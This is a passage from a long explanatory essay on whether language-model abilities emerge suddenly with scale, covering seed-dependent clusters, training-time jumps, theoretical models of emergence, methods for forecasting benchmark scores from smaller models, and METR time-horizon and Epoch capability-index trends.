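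However, a model would get 25% by guessing among four options. The gap mainly separates models that had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions from those that hadn't, so it doesn't show a jump in knowledge or reasoning. Resetting two parts of a finished model may also produce different variation from training a new one.

An experiment on English grammar suggests where the clusters come from. Models were trained to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, either moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Three-layer models formed one cluster at about 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The larger models followed a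 rule more consistently, but chance still affected which one they followed.

### Jumps during training

The jumps discussed so far are between finished models of different sizes. A single model can also change suddenly during training, which is easier to study because researchers can save as many intermediate versions as they like.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined saved versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds. In one task, the model saw the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to continue with 9. The probability it gave to 9 stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Most saved versions were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so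 the rise took less than 1% of training.

The timing varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

This suggests how jumps during training produce jumps across sizes. Suppose that doubling a model's size halves the typical time it takes to learn a skill, and that the time varies between seeds by about a factor of two either way. If a typical model with 100 million parameters learns the skill just as training ends, then these shares of runs learn it in time:

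| Parameters | Share of runs that learn the skill |
|---|---|
| 25 million | 2% |
| 50 million | 16% |
| 100 million | 50% |
| 200 million | 84% |
| 400 million | 98% |

Every run that learns the skill does so suddenly, but the share of runs that succeed rises gradually over a sixteenfold range of model sizes. This rise would be much sharper if all seeds learned at nearly the same time. Longer training could also shift the whole table, so the size at which the skill appears isn't fixed.

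To find out what changes inside the model, Baherwani and colleagues examined its attention patterns, which specify how much each head draws on each earlier token. They took the last saved version before the jump and replaced the patterns of selected heads with those from the first version after it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In the digit task, one important head drew on the previous token and another located the token to copy, and the model needed both. The method also made three other abilities appear earlier: repeating a word fragment seen before, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

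The experiment shows that the new attention patterns can produce the ability without the other changes in that interval. The researchers moved the patterns back by only one saved version, so it is less clear how much earlier the model could have used them. They also chose the heads that had the largest effect on the same prompt. Different prompts for one task became solvable at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

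Probability is a continuous score, but a linear plot of it can still hide early progress, such as a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. The loss would show such a rise clearly.

Baherwani and colleagues therefore provide stronger evidence by tracking the loss on an artificial task. A small Transformer received 16 random bits and had to compute 16 new bits. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each output bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply.

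The task itself explains the flat stretch. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits still gets the answer right only half the time, because the third bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged, so a continuous score has no partial progress to measure. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight from 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32. This fits the finding that patterns using around half the bits were hardest to learn, and that with 32 bits the model learned almost nothing but the simplest patterns in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the right bits, the flat stretch disappeared and the model learned almost at once.

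Researchers already knew of other jumps during training, such as grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and much later becomes able to solve new ones. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that researchers can detect parts of the eventual solution forming inside the network before its test score improves. In the examples from *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), useful internal features also develop before the sudden improvement, but there is no memorising stage. The models see each training example only once and start out poor on both the training problems and new ones.

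Induction heads are another case. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, this kind of attention head finds the earlier A and predicts B. Language models develop these heads during a short period of training, and their ability to learn from examples in a prompt improves sharply at the same time. The word-fragment task that Baherwani and colleagues used tests this ability.

### Smooth loss from sudden skills

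A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it learns individual skills suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful units first, and the usefulness of the k-th unit falls as a power law, k^(−(α+1)).

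Take α = 1 and suppose that every token depends on exactly one skill. The share of tokens that need the k-th skill is then proportional to 1/k². These numbers add up to about 1.645 over all k, so the most common skill covers 1/1.645 = 61% of tokens and the tenth covers 0.6%. Let the loss on a token be 1 before the model learns the relevant skill and 0 afterwards. The average loss is then the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks:

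| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from learning the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.0579 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.00605 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.000608 | 0.1% |

Learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss almost tenfold, so the curve approaches a power law. The steps start large but soon become too small to see. In general, the loss left after learning n skills is proportional to n^(−α), because it is the sum of the contributions from all the skills not yet learned.

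Now suppose that each skill takes up a million parameters. On a test of the hundredth skill alone, a model with 99 million parameters fails completely and one with 100 million succeeds completely. The average loss falls by only 1% from the first model to the second, which is about what the power law predicts. The smooth scaling laws described earlier are therefore not evidence against sudden jumps in particular abilities.

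The amount of training text can also limit which skills a model learns. If a model needs 1,000 examples of a skill, it must train on about 16 million tokens to learn the hundredth skill and 1.6 billion to learn the thousandth. Learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much text, so the loss falls only as the inverse square root of the amount of text.

Michaud and colleagues created an artificial dataset of 500 odd-or-even problems whose frequencies followed a power law, to match their assumptions. Networks learned the individual problems abruptly, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

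The jumps are less clear in language models. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary), the loss on a few tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several skills, but a gradual process would produce the same pattern. To roughly identify skills, they also grouped tokens by which parameters training would adjust to predict them better. The group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result only weakly supports the prediction.

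Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They note that apparent jumps on single tokens could be noise, and that training with several seeds would show whether the average loss falls smoothly or whether gradual progress is impossible. Later experiments suggest that learning can be sudden in each run even when the average loss over runs falls smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that Pythia abruptly learns to continue numbered lists, a skill Michaud's team had identified. But the timing varied with the seed and the model's size, so a skill's frequency alone doesn't determine when a model learns it.

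*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. A rival "Domino model", in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps, seems to fit published results better. The original model's basic idea is still useful, though. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why the benefit of a larger language model depends on how much distinct text is available.

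### When connected knowledge percolates

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but one piece of knowledge can make others more useful. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied this by training Transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties each thing could have, similar to a rule that telephones can't walk. Performance on several tasks began to improve suddenly around the points where the model learned the grammar and these rules.

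They compare the process to percolation, in which a connected path forms across a network once it has enough links. Here, each thing and each property is a dot, and a link joins a thing to a property when the training text has shown that they go together. If a model can use chains of these links to infer pairs it hasn't seen, its ability to infer them depends on whether the links form many small clusters or one very large one.

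Suppose there are E things and Q properties, and that the model has seen M pairs chosen at random. On average, each thing has links to M/E properties and each property to M/Q things. Following links from a thing to its properties, and from those to further things, multiplies the number of things reached by about

k = (M/E) × (M/Q) = M²/(E × Q).

A giant cluster forms when k exceeds 1, the same threshold as in a nuclear pile. Here k = 1 when M = √(E × Q), so with 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, the threshold is 2,000 pairs out of a possible 4 million. The model used by Lubana and colleagues gives the same square-root rule, and it predicted how the point of sudden improvement shifted when they changed the structure of their data.

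In an infinitely large network, the giant cluster's share of the dots is zero up to k = 1 and then rises continuously, so the curve has a corner. In a finite network, the corner is rounded. In a simple random network of N dots, the largest cluster at k = 1 contains roughly N^(−1/3) of the dots, which is about 10% for a thousand dots, 1% for a million and 0.1% for a billion.

The mathematics is exact for random links, but in real text some facts come up constantly and related facts tend to occur together. To apply the theory to a language model, we would need to know which facts count as linked and whether the model makes inferences along the chains.

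### A jump that theory can prove

Physicists have found learning problems with a true jump. The 2021 review *The Shape of Learning Curves* credits Györgyi with first demonstrating this more rigorously. In a simple version of the problem, a "teacher" has N hidden weights, each +1 or −1. It multiplies N random, normally distributed numbers by these weights, adds the results and outputs only whether the total is positive. A "student" attempts to infer the weights from P such examples.

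There are 2^N possible teachers with N binary weights, but the yes-or-no answers to P examples can form at most 2^P patterns. The chance of identifying the right teacher is therefore at most 2^(P−N), which goes to zero as N grows if the number of examples per weight, P/N, stays below 1.

With enough examples, the student can rule out every wrong candidate. A candidate with a share d of its weights wrong gives the wrong answer on a share

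e = arccos(1 − 2d)/π

of inputs. For example, one with 15% of its weights wrong gives the wrong answer about 25% of the time. It survives P examples with probability (1 − e)^P. The number of candidates with that many errors grows roughly as e_0^(N × H), where e_0 = 2.718… and H = −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d), using natural logarithms. The expected number of survivors is the product of these two quantities, so it shrinks as N grows if

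P/N > H / (−log(1 − e)).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of about 0.423/0.292 = 1.45 when d is about 15%. So above 1.45 examples per weight, the expected number of wrong candidates that fit all the examples goes to zero.

These two arguments prove that the change from impossible to certain happens between 1 and 1.45 examples per weight. A more detailed calculation from statistical physics gives about 1.245. At that point, the error rate of a typical candidate that fits all the examples drops from about 26% to zero. The error rate is a continuous score, and changing the scale of either axis does not remove the drop.

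For finite N, the change is gradual. With 20 weights, the chance of identifying the teacher is at most 25% after 18 examples and at least 92% after 40. With 100 weights, it is at most 0.1% after 90 examples and more than 99.9% after 200. Both cases go from 0.9 to 2 examples per weight, but the chance rises much more sharply with 100 weights.

The result depends on two assumptions that don't hold for language models. The first is that each weight can take only two values. If weights can take any value, the error falls gradually instead. The second is that the student can check every candidate set of weights, of which there are about 10^30 when N is 100. Language models are trained by making small adjustments to one set of weights, so training may fail to find a solution even when the examples fully determine it.

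### Do real networks sharpen with size?

Many other simplified learning problems have sharp boundaries between what is learnable and what isn't. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes models where the boundary becomes exact as the number of examples and the size of the network grow to infinity in a fixed ratio. *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (2023) reports that in one such theory of deep networks, the boundaries between regions that behave differently blur at finite width. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) found that a predicted transition persisted in networks with finite amounts of data.

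In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the physicists' test to networks learning modular addition. They enlarged the problem by raising p, the number at which sums wrap around to zero, and kept the network the same. For each p, they varied the share of all possible sums used for training and ran 50 random seeds. Their continuous score was how concentrated the network's internal activity had become in its five strongest patterns.

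The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper as p grew. For different values of p, the curves of a statistic used to locate phase transitions crossed near the same point, at a training share of about 39%. A closer look at values of p up to 397 put that point at about 42%. The variation between seeds at the transition also kept growing with p. If the change were merely steep, this variation would level off, but a curve that grows without limit fitted it better than one that levels off.

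This is some of the best evidence for a phase transition in a trained network. But Bi and colleagues compared only two simple curves, and a network of fixed size might run out of capacity at much larger p. They also couldn't tell whether the measure would jump or only change slope abruptly in an infinitely large problem. They plotted the measure against the share of examples used for training, so the result doesn't imply a threshold in model size or training time.

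Language models would need a similar test of whether the jump gets sharper as the problem, rather than the network, grows. Bi and colleagues argue that changing a network's width, depth or parameter count changes the kind of model as well as its size. For each length of sum, researchers could train models of several sizes, with many random seeds at each size, and check whether the success rate rises over a narrower range of model sizes as the sums get longer.

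Baherwani and colleagues did something similar with another artificial task, in which a model had to learn rules for updating a row of coloured cells. As they lengthened the row from 4 to 256 cells, the loss went from falling smoothly to staying flat and then dropping. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. But the flat stretch also got longer, so the change counts as the sharpening that a phase transition requires only if the drop narrowed relative to that stretch. When the researchers directed the model's attention to the relevant cells, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps and no longer depended on the length of the row. The difficulty was therefore in finding the relevant cells, and a different architecture or training method could remove it without making the model larger.

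## Can a jump be predicted from smaller models?

The sharpness of a change doesn't determine whether it can be predicted. Fermi's pile had a real threshold, and Fermi calculated in advance which layer would bring the pile to it. OpenAI also accurately predicted the loss of GPT-4, which fell gradually. But Wei notes that on a test of writing English in phonetic symbols, even the loss has a large kink, which is hard to predict from smaller models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found abilities that improve smoothly but at a growing rate, so forecasts based on small models are too low.

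The mirage argument was mainly about how sharp the jumps are. Wei replied that it was an open question whether smooth measures such as loss could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Several teams have since tried to make such predictions.

### From loss to accuracy

Most forecasts first extrapolate a measure that improves smoothly in small models, such as the loss on correct answers, and then use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into accuracy. That second curve has to come from models whose loss and accuracy are both known. If every small model scores at chance, their results can't show how low the loss must go before accuracy rises.

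The Marin Community, a group that develops models in the open, had this problem with Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to the model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The team therefore fitted the second curve, which predicts accuracy, to other developers' models. For the first step, a forecast registered in advance predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the model itself.

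Borrowing the second curve is riskier. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but only if they trained on the same data. Measuring the loss on the test answers, as Marin did, probably reduces this problem without removing it.

Even a good loss forecast can give a bad accuracy forecast. Suppose that accuracy follows the S-curve 1/(1 + e^((loss − m)/0.05)), where m is the loss at which accuracy is 50%. Accuracy then rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls by 0.22 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. For realistic errors, we can use *Meta Models* (2026), which compares forecasts of general text loss for seven of the larger Delphi runs. The average error was 0.149 nats for a plain Chinchilla fit, 0.018 for the Delphi team's forecast and 0.009 for the best method. If the predicted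 loss is too low by these amounts, the accuracy forecasts are:

| Error in predicted loss | Forecast if true accuracy is 1% | Forecast if true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 nats | 1.2% | 54% |
| 0.018 nats | 1.4% | 59% |
| 0.149 nats | 17% | 95% |

An error of 0.018 nats has little effect on the flat part of the curve but shifts the prediction by nine points in the middle. A steeper curve would make that shift larger.

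However, a steep accuracy curve doesn't make it harder to forecast how much compute an ability needs. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, an error of 0.018 nats in the predicted loss is equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in compute at 10^23 FLOP, whatever the curve's shape. The factor rises to about three at 10^25 FLOP because the loss falls more slowly there. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about one model's score and still know roughly how much compute the ability needs.

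### Counting rare successes

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two successful forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth. For the second forecast, OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute, much as in the exact-match formula described earlier.

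OpenAI registered the coding forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plots only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reports that forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. These results don't show that OpenAI could predict an ability that smaller models lacked, because the fit used only problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts.

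The report also gives an example where extrapolation would have failed. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Hu and colleagues used repeated sampling to measure abilities that ordinary tests would score as zero. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. If it takes K attempts to get r successes, the estimated success rate is r/K. The method can detect an improvement from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000, though this takes a lot of computation. It doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses would hide such small improvements.

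They trained two series of models with different data and used those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate at 2.4 billion:

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

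The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% error, but the other results suggest this was partly luck. The forecasts also extrapolate over only a small increase in compute. Each model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. All the success rates were below 6%, so none of the tests covered the steep part of a curve.

Hu and colleagues found accelerating abilities in five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from examples. Success rates on those five rose faster than the exact-match formula allows with any fixed exponent. The other three tasks had too little data. The need to get several steps right can't explain the acceleration, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits how fast the whole answer improves. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model has several ways of solving a task,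 and that one that improves faster with scale eventually takes over.

Suppose one method of solving a task succeeds with probability e^(−5 × N^(−0.2)) and another with probability e^(−20/N), where N is the number of parameters in billions, and a model's score is the success rate of the better method. With 1 billion parameters, the first method works 0.7% of the time and the second about twice in a billion attempts. The first remains better up to 5.7 billion parameters, where both succeed 2.9% of the time. A forecaster who tested only smaller models would predict a score of 6% at 20 billion parameters, but the second method would give 37%. More sampling would not have helped much, because the first method's successes would have hidden the second's.

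A formula with two methods fit the observed curves better. But it has four adjustable constants instead of two, and Hu and colleagues call their own test of the explanation superficial.

### Making the test easier

A forecaster can also fine-tune small models on examples of a task until they can do it, then estimate how models would perform without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more training examples increased the difference. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

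"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" used saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, to predict the loss at which larger versions would start to improve on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats, and several were much closer. A 0.1-nat margin is wide, because under the corrected Chinchilla law, lowering the loss by that much from its value at 10^22 FLOP takes about eight times the compute. With the stronger saved versions withheld, the method still worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. On tests of common sense and grammar, the figures were only 1.9 and 2.3 times.

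For a harder test, they used Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in a coding benchmark called APPS. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, but couldn't check this because no LLaMA 2 model is that large.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the model hints instead of extra training. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or a solution with some of the words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the weaker one writes. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, even in models that score almost zero without them.

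The formula combines the hint level and the logarithm of compute in a single S-curve. If a hint helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, a small model's performance with the hint shows how a model trained with a hundred times the compute would perform without it. The fit uses results from every hint level, and the forecast sets the hint level to zero.

With the third kind of hint, a forecast from Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst forecast, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, was nearly 100% for a larger one that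 scored 12%.

This is the best evidence so far that people can predict large models' scores from smaller models that almost always fail. It covers a thousandfold increase in compute, far more than the tests by Hu's and Snell's teams. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after looking at results for the large models too, so forecasts registered in advance would be a harder test. The ordinary S-curve is also a weak baseline when fitted only to scores near zero. And the method needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities people most want to predict.

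### How often do the forecasts fail?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Most of the tasks were therefore hard to forecast, though not always because performance jumped.

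Scores on the same task could also follow different trends in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data seemed better.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score weaken the correlation with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share of questions with such a strong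 correlation fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available options, and it fell further when they converted the result into right or wrong.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model doubles the probability of the right one from 1% to 2%. If the probability of the wrong one rises from 0.9% to 2.1%, the right option's share of their combined probability falls from 53% to 49%, and the model now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict both probabilities. The Brier score removed apparent jumps in the mirage paper but did not solve this problem, so a smooth score can still be hard to predict.

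Prediction works better for tests where models write out their answers. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted the largest Pythia model's GSM8K results from those of smaller ones. Forecasts based on compute became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The constants in another formula, based on the probability of a worked solution, stayed stable over a factor of 100,000, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as those based on compute.

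Some predictions may fail because the small models were trained carelessly. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings, such as learning rates, they tried at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law for the loss. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a developer who tunes them badly could mistake the larger models' lower sensitivity for a sudden improvement. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors still compound when researchers extrapolate the loss.

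Other recent methods have reduced forecasting errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict accuracy from a model's earlier results, without assuming any formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each word of an expert's solution. This roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute. These results improve on those from 2025 but don't overturn the earlier findings, because forecasts with a low average error can still be badly wrong on individual tasks.

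### What can a forecaster say in advance?

If a test has worked solutions, a forecaster with a carefully trained series of small models can now give an expected score for a larger one. The Delphi results suggest an error of several points, since forecasts from nine different sets of smaller models were off by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at most. The error margins that standard statistical software provides may be too small, because *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) finds that the usual confidence intervals for loss are too narrow beyond the range of compute used in the fit.

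When performance is likely to rise steeply with scale, it is more useful to forecast the range of model sizes where the rise will occur than a single score. The APPS forecast of 250 to 500 billion parameters is a good example, because it would be wrong if the ability appeared outside that range. The forecast applies only to models trained in the same way on similar data, and better data could make the ability appear in smaller models.

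If runs that differ only in their seed fall into two clusters, the forecast should give the probability that a run lands in the higher one. In the earlier example, each of the model's runs scores either 80% or zero, so no run scores the average of 48%. A more useful forecast is that a single run has a 60% chance of success and three runs have a 94% chance of at least one success. Estimating such a probability takes many runs, since even 12 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. The rate may also change with model size.

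Seeds also affect forecasts of the average score. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one seed for each Delphi compute budget, their average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. They had only one run at 10^23 FLOP, so even an accurate forecast of its score doesn't show how much another run's score might have differed.

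## Is the exponential growth in task length a product of its scale?

Many forecasters extrapolate a model's time horizon because forecasts of test scores don't show when AI will be able to do a week's work. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This exponential growth could reflect something about AI, or it could come from how human working time increases as tasks get harder.

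### How METR measures a horizon

METR gives people and AI agents (models that can run programs and use other tools) the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If three contractors take one, two and eight hours, for example, the length is about 2.5 hours. Each agent gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits this curve to its results:

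success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the length of a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, and each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling raises the odds of failure 1.8-fold. This is the Hill equation again, with h/t as the input and an exponent of 0.87. Success falls gradually, from 90% to 10% over a 160-fold increase in task length.

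The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. With β at 0.6, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

The growth rate is better established than the time horizons themselves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved nearly everything in the test suite and the human completion times for the few very long tasks were often guesses.

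*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. Counting contractors' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. We should expect this because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

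An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that stronger contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, and METR's public data can't rule this out. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

### The November 2026 update

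By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update, published on 20 November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time.

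Models did less well when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress on evaluation design, where METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But these ratings only rank the models, so they can't show whether the improvement was exponential, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

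The difference probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's older tasks had answers of that kind. A 3.6-month doubling time on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how quickly models are getting better at choosing a research direction.

### How the capability index sets its intervals

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a very different picture, in which the best models improve along a fairly straight line without any logarithmic axis. Epoch AI builds it from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have taken only a minority of the tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

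score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart.

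The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later one of 150 because it changed the scale. This doesn't affect comparisons between score differences, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect comparisons between temperature differences.

A deeper problem is that the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the S-shaped formula, which statisticians call the link function. Other link functions would put the same scores at different distances. This table compares two improvements on a single benchmark, from 50% to 90% and from 90% to 99%:

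| Link function | Second improvement as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| Logistic (used by Epoch) | 1.1 |
| Normal (based on the bell curve) | 0.8 |
| Straight line | 0.2 |

The scores alone hardly favour one link over another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of 4 August, points out that in Epoch's own comparison the logistic link explained 86.4% of the variation and a straight line with cut-offs at both ends explained 86.8%. The choice makes little difference to the broad trend, because each benchmark mostly compares models that score near the middle. Even replacing the index with each model's rank gives a similar graph, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

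However, these alternatives all keep another assumption, that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape when plotted against the same capability scale. Suppose we define K = e^C and G = e^D. Epoch's formula then becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + G^α),

which predicts exactly the same scores for every model. If C rises by the same amount every year, K grows exponentially. No benchmark result could tell us whether C or K is the true measure of capability, so the index can't show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

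### Does capability have a natural vertical axis?

METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. The main difference is that METR measures each task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, while Epoch has to infer it from scores. The logarithm of the horizon therefore corresponds to Epoch's index, and the two correlate well across models. Lewis concludes that the two graphs are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

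Lewis also found that the share of METR's tasks a model completes rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its horizon. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a model that completes 60% of the tasks has a horizon about 32 times as long as one that completes 30%. This is roughly what we would expect if task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. Each doubling of the horizon would then add about one seventeenth of the tasks to those a model can complete. If the share of tasks completed rose at a steady rate from model to model, the horizon would grow exponentially.

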